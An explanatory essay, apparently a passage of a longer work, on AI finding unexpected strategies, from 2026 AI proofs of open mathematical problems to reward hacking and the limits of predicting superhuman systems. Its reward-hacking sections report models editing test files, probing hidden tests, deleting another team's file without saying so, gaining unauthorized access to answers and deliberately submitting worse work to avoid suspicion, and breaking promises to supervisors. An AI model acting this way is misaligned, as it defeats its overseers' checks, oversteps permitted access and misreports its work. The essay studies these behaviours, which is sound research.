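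Researchers also find it hard to establish which strategies a base model learned from human writing, because some may have come from another model's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's base model was trained on web text that included answers by OpenAI's models, so it could have learned by imitation any strategy that reward training had produced in those models. Such exposure is presumably more common for models trained on more recent text.

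The more serious limitation is that these experiments can only show whether a strategy is new to the model. The researchers invented the puzzles and knew how to solve them, and the mathematics benchmarks use problems with known answers. A method that no person had used would have earned the same reward as a standard one, and nobody was looking for one. Move 37 attracted attention because it surprised people who knew Go well. The comparable evidence for language models comes from previously unsolved problems, including those in mathematics that AI systems solved in 2026.

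## Open mathematical problems solved with AI in 2026

In mathematics, the equivalent of Move 37 would be a correct result reached by a route that strong mathematicians would not have tried. Correctness is easier to establish than the novelty of the route, because a proof is either valid or invalid. Only specialists can judge whether the route was new, by comparing it with what they and their colleagues had tried.

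### Counterexamples as a game

In 2021 Adam Wagner, a mathematician at Tel Aviv University, used reinforcement learning to look for counterexamples, which are examples that disprove a general claim. Quanta Magazine's *In New Math Proofs, Artificial Intelligence Plays to Win* illustrates the method with the simple conjecture that 2x − x² is negative for every number x. The program guesses a number and receives the value of 2x − x² as its score. Guesses closer to 1 score higher, so the program moves towards 1, and any guess between 0 and 2 disproves the conjecture.

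One of the real problems concerned square tables of 0s and 1s. The permanent of such a table is the number of ways to pick one 1 from each row so that no two share a column. Richard Brualdi and Lei Cao had conjectured how large the permanent can be if the table doesn't contain a certain pattern. Wagner's program filled in tables one entry at a time, and its score was the permanent minus a penalty if the pattern appeared. For sizes 4 × 4 and up, it found tables without the pattern whose permanents were larger than conjectured, with a little help from Wagner on the larger tables.

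Wagner tried dozens of problems and solved four, none of them "super-important" by his own account. The program had no human examples to copy, so its discoveries came from the score alone. The score rose gradually as the tables improved, like the partial credit in the experiments with language models. Proofs can rarely be scored this way, because one false step invalidates the argument.

### The proof checker as referee

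DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's kind of learning to proofs written in Lean, a proof checker. In game terms, the position is the set of statements that remain unproved, a move is one step of the argument, and a win is a proof that Lean accepts. The program learned by trying to prove a very large number of statements. Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths* credits AlphaProof with 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But a separate DeepMind program for geometry solved one of the four problems that earned those points.

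Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a small program that applies a few logical axioms and rejects any step that doesn't follow from them. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The kernel's result, like the final score in Go, doesn't depend on how promising a step looks to experts. A mathematician might give up on an argument that looks hopeless, just as commentators took Move 37 for an error, but Lean accepts any valid proof.

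A proof checker's result is more conclusive than a Go result, because an accepted proof needs no further test, whereas a win shows only that the moves were good enough against that opponent. But a proof checker is a worse source of reward. Nearly every attempt at a hard theorem fails and earns nothing, while one side wins every game of self-play, so a program needs many easier statements to learn from first.

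Lean also confirms only that the code proves the formal statement, so someone must check that this statement matches the intended problem. When a written proof comes with a Lean version, checking the Lean version may not verify the written argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written argument.

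### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid does well, giving about

n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, and mathematicians generally thought this was probably true.

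In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model found arrangements of n points with about n^(1 + δ) pairs exactly one unit apart for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero, so the advantage over the grid eventually grows without limit. The arrangements come from algebraic number theory, which studies generalisations of the whole numbers. Days later the mathematician Will Sawin used the same reasoning to get a better result. According to ScienceAlert, even Sawin's arrangements overtake the grid only at around 10^2,000,000 points. Nobody could have found them by drawing examples, and a program that scored small arrangements, as Wagner's did, would have kept returning to the grid.

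People did very little of the work. OpenAI was evaluating a general-purpose model, which worked from a prompt that the company later published. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". But he also noted that many of the ideas were already in the literature, and that for these an expert would have needed at most a suggestion to look something up. Melissa Lee, the mathematician who wrote the ScienceAlert article, thinks an expert with a few hints could probably have reached the same proof.

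The hints Gowers describes would have pointed to known mathematics. The model seems to have had an advantage because it knew the relevant literature in several fields and kept working on an approach that specialists had little reason to pursue, since most of them expected the conjecture to be true. In that respect the result resembles Move 37, which was a familiar kind of move played in a place that convention ruled out.

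### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends a pair (x, y) to

(u, v) = (x + y², y)

This map has an inverse that also consists of polynomials, (x, y) = (u − v², v). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks area near each point, equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. Over the decades, mathematicians offered many proofs that turned out to contain errors.

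In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, tweeted that the conjecture was false. Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample that day. Alberto (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that the model worked alone.

A counterexample of this kind is easy to check with algebra software, which can confirm that the determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which is impossible for a map with an inverse. Finding one is much harder. Three polynomials of degree 10 in three variables have 858 coefficients in total. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^409 combinations to try.

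Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, judged it "highly unlikely" that the model had found the counterexample by brute force. Alberto takes this as a sign of creativity. It does show that something narrowed the search, as the imitation policy did for AlphaGo, but that could have been familiar algebra or an idea nobody had used. The counterexample is only a list of polynomials, so it doesn't show which. Tao worked through it at length with another model, GPT-5.6, to make it seem less miraculous. A disproof by example also gives mathematicians less to build on than a new theory would. Noam Brown, who built Libratus and now works at OpenAI, similarly said in August that his own company's model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics".

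### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s above 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, its zeros (the values of s at which it equals zero) have real parts between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that these real parts are all ½.

The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. If one had real part β, the number of primes up to x would sometimes differ from its smooth estimate by roughly x^β. At x = 10^12, the error would be about a million if β is ½ and 60 billion if β is 0.9. Almost everyone believed the hypothesis, and many theorems in number theory assume it.

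Two AI results came before the proof. In August, a paper that lists Claude (2026) as its author proved that at least two thirds of the zeros have real part ½. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the paper seemed to supply one. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) includes an annotated transcript of a copy of Claude working for three and a half hours on an approach that another copy had assigned to it. The copy found that the approach failed, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested.

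In October OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of all the Riemann zeta function's zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Specialists who studied the 199-page paper recognised many of its ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that it used things people had toyed with but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together".

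Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable version. He later explained that the 250,000-page written version reported in newspapers was a joke. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the proof was correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reports compiling all 175,187 files and checking the 1.5 million definitions and theorems behind the result with a second, independently written kernel, with no errors.

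### Who did what in the Riemann proof

In a four-page statement, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler related problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To limit how many solutions an equation can have, Stepanov built an auxiliary polynomial with a zero repeated M times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most D/M solutions, and for a given D a larger M gives a better limit.

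Mathematicians create repeated zeros by making derivatives vanish as well, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge had noticed that an argument in OpenAI's October release was a version of Stepanov's without the repetition. He combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding real setting. There, a chain of theta lifts replaced the repeated zeros. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain replaces one repetition. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

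Alpöge says that Claude then went far beyond him and that he has not yet mastered some parts of the argument. He works for the company that makes Claude, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he has not revealed his prompts or his computing budget. Still, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) says the proof seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt.

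Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago who blogs as Persiflage, writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that he can't tell how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill in using AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power. He suspects both played a part. The timing supports him, since Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's release on 6 October and ends about six weeks later. So whatever Alpöge's preparation contributed, one of the starting points was a competitor's AI-generated argument.

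### New ideas or familiar ones

Keating's first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients" from the October proof. If he is right, the new proof would be the best candidate among these results for a method nobody had tried. But Keating spoke within days of the release, before anyone could explain the argument, and Alpöge's account links the proof to OpenAI's work.

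Others noted how much existing mathematics the proof uses. Torres reports that Tao, on a first look, found that it draws on much of the Langlands program (a network of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with the study of symmetry) and on arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique.

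Later studies have clarified the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts.

1. A limit on the primes. Over certain long ranges of x, a weighted sum over the primes can't exceed its expected value by much more than √x. The proof needs a limit in one direction only.

2. No zeros to the right. A zero with real part above ½ would eventually push the sum past that limit, so no such zero exists.

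3. Symmetry. Zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1. A zero to the left of ½ would have a partner to the right, so every zero has real part ½.

The second and third parts use well-understood mathematics. The first part, which uses the theta lifts, is the difficult one and presumably contains most of the novelty. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers reduces this part to thirteen statements that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. Lean has checked every step of the first part, but no one has yet published a full explanation of it that specialists could use to judge whether its ideas are new.

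The proof's initial length is a poor guide to its depth. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000 by 25 November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The method also seems useful beyond the original problem. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family of functions, in a formal proof that assumes three published theorems.

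In March, Tao had said that proving the hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. So far the proof looks more like a new connection. It combines existing theories on a scale no one had attempted, and includes at least one step that astonished the specialist who was guiding it. The October proof and the unit-distance result also fit this description, though specialists recognised their ingredients more easily.

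Combining existing ideas doesn't make the results less impressive, since most human mathematics does the same. But none of the specialists has yet identified a concept in these proofs as foreign to human mathematics.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

AlphaGo's imitation policy estimated how unlikely a person was to play Move 37. The equivalent for the unit-distance result would be the probability that the base model would produce the same construction. If it did so once in a thousand attempts, reward training would mostly have increased the frequency of an idea the base model could already produce, as one side of the debate over sharpening argues. Reward training would have contributed much more if the base model never produced the construction in a billion attempts.

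The laboratories have published nothing that would allow this comparison. A model's success on an open problem could come from the mathematics it read in pretraining, from reinforcement learning, from its size, or from many attempts of which people see only the successful one. Outsiders can't run the base models or count the failed attempts.

| Result | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture | The prompt and an account of the model's reasoning |
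| Two thirds of the zeta zeros | A statement of who contributed what, and a transcript of one copy's messages without its private reasoning |
| Riemann hypothesis | The Lean code, and Alpöge's description of the work |

Alberto describes a 50-year-old conjecture about graphs that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, proved in July. The prompt told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, and it produced a proof after one. OpenAI said the tokens needed for ten results it released in August would have cost about $2,000 at its public prices. The company did not say whether that figure includes unsuccessful attempts, and Brown said the team had tried other major problems without success. In September, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI put millions of dollars' worth of computing into a group of problems, and a week later it announced its Navier–Stokes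 result.

The evidence that reinforcement learning contributed is therefore clearest for the least important mathematical results. Wagner's program learned only from its score, and AlphaProof is known to have learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs. The models behind the 2026 results presumably had a great deal of reinforcement learning too, and experiments on smaller models show that it can lead a model to solutions it almost never reached before. It probably contributed to these proofs, but nobody outside the laboratories can say how much.

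### What people expected

When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for seven problems in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint. Forecasts were still too cautious weeks before the Riemann proof. In October 2026 Tao suggested that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be solved in 2050. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven problems by the end of the year, Understanding AI reports.

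A few people made better predictions, including one who bet $200 in 2024 that a proof would come by the end of 2026. But the date is much easier to predict than the method, and no one predicted that the proof would use a chain of √X theta lifts. For the unit-distance conjecture, even the answer contradicted what most specialists believed.

Checking these results took far less time than finding them. Algebra software can check the Jacobian counterexample directly. The Lean community took one day to confirm a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years and that its discoverer did not fully understand.

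## Reward hacking: effective strategies nobody wanted

Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a program that gets its reward from Lean has to prove the statement it is given. Most rewards are easier to earn without doing the intended task. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players get points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI researchers trained a program to maximize its points and expected it to learn to race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was still superhuman, 20% higher on average than that of human players.

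Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior. They included the boat alongside Move 37 and Libratus's overbets because they think the same optimization process drives both the breakthroughs and the exploits.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues sort the exploits by whether the flaw is in the reward or the environment. A system with a flawed reward can follow the rules and still do the wrong thing, as the boat did. In a flawed environment, the reward may describe the goal correctly, but a bug or missing rule lets the system collect the reward without meeting the challenge.

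Researchers use a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II to test cooperation between programs. One version rewarded the programs for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that recover over time. The programs learned to let the enemy recover, because damaging the same shields repeatedly could earn more than destroying the unit. For example, if a unit has 100 points of shield and 100 points of health, destroying it earns 200 points, while stripping its shield five times, with pauses for it to recover, earns 500 and leaves the unit alive to be damaged again.

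In experiments without the damage reward, the results kept improving, and the researchers thought the programs were learning to fight. When they looked at the games, they saw that the units were running out of the area in which the learning programs controlled them. StarCraft's own computer player then took over and fought the battle fairly well. The designers changed the boundary to prevent this. They could instead have repaired the reward by subtracting points for leaving the area, so there is no sharp distinction here between a faulty reward and a faulty environment.

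Flawed rewards often start as partial credit. In NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back. Programs almost never manage this, so a reward for the amulet alone would teach them almost nothing. Researchers usually reward the game's score, which also rises when the player kills monsters or collects gold. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed near the top of the dungeon, killing monsters. The language model that learned the factory puzzles got stuck earning partial credit in a similar way.

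### A false Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues gave their NetHack program the more modest task of reaching a character called the Oracle, found somewhere on levels 4 to 9. The environment counted the task as done when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the player. The researchers added a second reward based on a language model's judgment of what looks like progress in the game. They expected the program to learn to fight, manage its supplies and find its way down.

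The program succeeded in 40% of its games, on a task that earlier methods had often failed completely. When researchers reviewed the games, they found that it spent all its time on the first level, looking for a monster called the yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, and every monster on the screen then changes its appearance at random at every step. Eventually, one of them looked like the Oracle. If the game chose among 400 appearances with equal probability, a single monster that stayed next to the player for 1,000 steps would have a 92% chance of looking like the Oracle at least once.

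Earlier programs had trained in the same environment without finding this trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the language model's guidance made their program better at exploring, so it came across rarer parts of the game. A program also needs to explore well to find good moves that people almost never play, and the same exploration turns up loopholes.

### Hide-and-seek

In 2019 OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with walls, ramps and movable blocks. Hiders earned rewards for staying hidden and seekers for finding them. The researchers hoped competition would produce inventive strategies of the kind people might try.

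The play area originally had no boundaries, so the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area, and the games then went more or less as they had hoped. The hiders learned to block the doorways of their rooms, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls.

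The next strategies exploited the simulator. It let players push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the game.

The same training run, with the same reward, produced both the barricades OpenAI wanted and the surfing it didn't want. A win by surfing counted as much as any other win, so people could not find the bug from the results alone and had to look at how the players were moving.

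### Passing the tests without writing the program

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a similar case in programming. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used reinforcement learning to train two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks. Redwood wanted code that did the task, but the reward depended only on whether the finished work passed a set of tests. Both models learned to change the files containing the tests.

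The share of tests passed would have looked like steady progress. The edited files and the models' written reasoning reveal the behavior. Of the two models, gpt-oss-120b wrote more explicitly about earning the reward.

Redwood made these models to study reward hacking, but evaluators have found similar behavior in models that nobody trained for that purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search old records of AI agents taking standard coding tests, and people checked each case the tool reported. Some agents had solved a task by finding information that would not have been available in the situation the test was meant to imitate. According to Højmark and colleagues, the nonprofit evaluator METR found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its interim submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other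 public model it had run in the same setup.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives cheating rates for 20 models. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that each model attempts every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

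| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean much less. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, so adding or removing one tempting scenario could change the order at the top. The rates also describe only the scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so we can't infer from them how often the same models cheat in ordinary use.

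Evaluators can also miss cases. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to read an agent's reasoning and actions and flag any step that goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. The institute treats the resulting figures as lower bounds.

An agent's surroundings, as well as its model, affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see what their teammates had submitted. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else do so. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the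 others.

### Following the task or following the grader

We can't tell from a model's cheating rate why it behaves well the rest of the time. It may be trying to do what its developers want, or it may be trying to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. Both motives lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader.

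1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news stories and papers, that describe invented preferences. In one set, OpenAI's grader favors code that builds a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, while OpenAI's leaders want a step-by-step loop. Neither style is more correct.

2. They trained one copy of the model on this set and another copy on a set with the two preferences swapped. The documents never showed an AI acting on them.

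3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions:

   gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when the leaders want them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points, which means the grader had more influence than the leaders. The gap would be negative if the leaders had more influence.

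The design needs two opposing preferences because otherwise a model may assume that the parties agree. In early trials with only one preference, models trained to please one party adopted another party's preference, reasoning that the first would probably share it. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a capable model might recognize a test.

They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leaders or a made-up European law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less.

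The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
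|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was less honest than the earlier one under one belief and more honest under the other, so its honesty had come to depend more on what it thought would earn a reward. Before seeing any of the documents, it already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents about honesty changed its behavior far more than the others did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

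These results come from a single training run. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed in the other two, and the released o3 had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. A separate test supports the method. On short programming tasks, Redwood's test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b averaged a gap of 86 points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned reward hacking less strongly.

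### What separates a discovery from a hack

In both Move 37 and box surfing, a system did something that people had not considered, and did it because it led to wins. The policy gradient rule uses only probabilities and rewards, so the designers' intentions matter only as far as the reward reflects them.

Reward hacks differ from creative strategies in how well the reward matched what people wanted. Both can be surprising, and both can follow the rules, as surfing did in the simulator. Go players want to win under the rules of Go, and AlphaGo's reward measured exactly that. Poker allows bets of any size and Diplomacy allows betrayal, so few people would call Libratus's overbets or Diplodocus's attack on an ally a hack. OpenAI wanted inventive hiding and seeking, but its reward measured only who found whom.

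People sometimes work out what they intended only after seeing the behavior. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a program to control the magnets that hold very hot gas in place in a fusion reactor. The physicists had spent years refining their own controllers and doubted that a neural network could match them. The program kept the gas stable for two seconds, partly by using coils that the designers had meant for another purpose. The physicists agreed that it had found a new control strategy, but asked the team never to use it again because the strain might break the machine. No one had thought to include this limit in the reward. The team retrained the program without those coils, and it still succeeded.

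The program could not have known about the strain, but language models have read a great deal about what people want. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave leading agents tasks with an honest solution and an easy shortcut. Models trained more intensively in reasoning took the shortcuts more reliably, and not because they had misunderstood the task. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model once gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

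That is hard to explain unless the model knew it was not doing what people wanted. But knowing what people want doesn't help in training if a model that ignores it gets the same reward.

### How far repairs help

Developers can often fix a specific flaw in a reward or an environment. In 2017 researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge short videos of it. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. In another project, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labeled the skills they required. The first began adding comments that claimed skills the puzzles didn't need, and the second included those skills in its labels. The researchers then hid the comments from the second model. In each case, someone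 had to notice the trick before it could be fixed, and the hide-and-seek players found new tricks after the researchers had blocked earlier ones.

Using several kinds of checks makes cheating easier to notice. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to catch it in programming tasks: extra tests hidden from the agent, a search for edited test files, and a language model that judges the work. The language model caught the clear cases very well, and the hidden tests added little.

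Gray Swan's results are the best evidence that developers can greatly reduce cheating. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable. More capable models therefore don't necessarily cheat more. Alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, is a plausible reason for the low rates, but the tracker measures behavior and can't show which part of the training produced it.

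A 2025 Anthropic study shows how such training can fall short. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive people and sabotage work. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not when programming. Anthropic had more success with training instructions that described the cheating as allowed. Cheating then no longer led to lying and sabotage, though the model did not necessarily cheat less. Strict warnings against cheating made the wider misbehavior worse.

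Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model mainly pursues its grader's approval, training against bad behavior may teach it only what the grader checks. When they stated in the prompt what the grader and the users preferred, some models recognized the situation as a test, and GPT-5.5 submitted the code that users would prefer. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so they stay out of training data, but a model can recognize a test it has never seen.

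## What can be predicted about a system that outperforms people

Developers test models for cheating because they want to forecast how the models will behave in use. Forecasting is harder when the system is better at the task than the people making the forecast. The standard argument for this goes back to the novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge recalled trying to write a story along the lines of the first artificially amplified human mind. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to build, turns the difficulty into an argument about chess:

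1. Anyone who could predict exactly what Deep Blue would play in every position could make the same moves and play as well as Deep Blue.
2. Deep Blue's programmers could not play as well as Deep Blue.
3. They therefore could not predict all of its moves.
4. They could still predict that it would steer the game towards a win, so they could be surer of the result than of the moves.

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators, said in 2016 that the team had no idea what moves the program would come up with. But they had chosen its reward, and they knew it measured winning.

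### Testing the argument

Someone who could predict a chess program's every move could play as well as the program, because making a move takes no skill beyond choosing it. This doesn't hold for hurdling, where someone who foresaw every step of a champion's race would still lose it. The argument also assumes that people make the prediction by their own thinking. AlphaGo's team could have run a second copy of the program to predict its moves, but they would have learned nothing about a position until the copy had faced it, and even then the copy might have chosen differently. In poker, playing as well as a program doesn't require an exact forecast. Someone who knew how often Libratus took each action in each situation could copy those frequencies and play as well, without knowing what it would do in the next hand.

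The third step rules out only a complete forecast. An observer who foresaw 95% of a program's 75 moves in a game of Go would miss about four, and four better moves can decide a game between strong players. A system that people can't predict also need not be better than they are. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a program might search possibilities that people handle badly and still be less competent overall. The program that beats KataGo with ring-shaped groups but loses to amateurs is close to an example.

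The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three because it also depends on knowing how the program chooses its moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer who has no idea which it prefers gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly. The difference comes from knowing that Deep Blue compares moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the whole game from that fact and wouldn't need separate beliefs about the next move and the outcome, but people can't do that.

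If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought very unlikely, the observer should also think Deep Blue more likely to win than before, since it has probably found a strong move, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

The commentators in Seoul who took Move 37 for an error were treating AlphaGo like RandomBlue, a hypothetical program that picks its moves at random. Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo made a series of surprising moves that really were bad, so a spectator who had learned from Move 37 to trust every strange move would have been wrong. A surprising move is evidence of strength only while the program's evaluations are reliable, and a spectator who can't judge the position has no easy way to check whether they are.

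Arbital also notes an exception for very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people may already know the best play and so can predict a perfect player exactly.

### The next action

People can guess a superhuman program's next move much better than chance. In the first 60 moves of a game, professionals choose KataGo's preferred move about 40% of the time, while a random choice would match it roughly 1 time in 300. This is a reasonable objection to Vinge's argument, since few practical purposes need a perfect forecast. People can learn roughly how a program plays, or how long its games last, from forecasts that are often wrong in detail.

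Sequences are much harder to predict than single moves. If each guess is independent and has a 40% chance of being right, the chance of predicting ten moves in a row is about 1 in 10,000, and the chance for 30 is about 1 in a trillion. Some misses fall on positions with several equally good moves, where they don't matter. Others fall on the moves that make the program better than people, such as Move 37, which AlphaGo's model of human play gave a very low probability.

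Whether partial prediction is enough depends on how much harm a single wrong prediction can do. In Go, a wrong prediction does the forecaster no harm. But an AI agent working on real computers might take 1,000 actions in a task. If people had a 99.9% chance of foreseeing each action, independently of the others, there would still be a 63% chance that they failed to foresee at least one. That action could delete a file that someone else needs, even if people foresaw all the others.

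### The outcome

Forecasts of results can be very good when the task stays the same. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858 in fast games. The Elo formula converts a rating gap into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 327 points above its opponent should win 87% of games. This forecast doesn't require knowing any of the player's moves. AlphaGo Zero had that lead over AlphaGo Master, and it won 89 of their 100 games, played with two hours a side.

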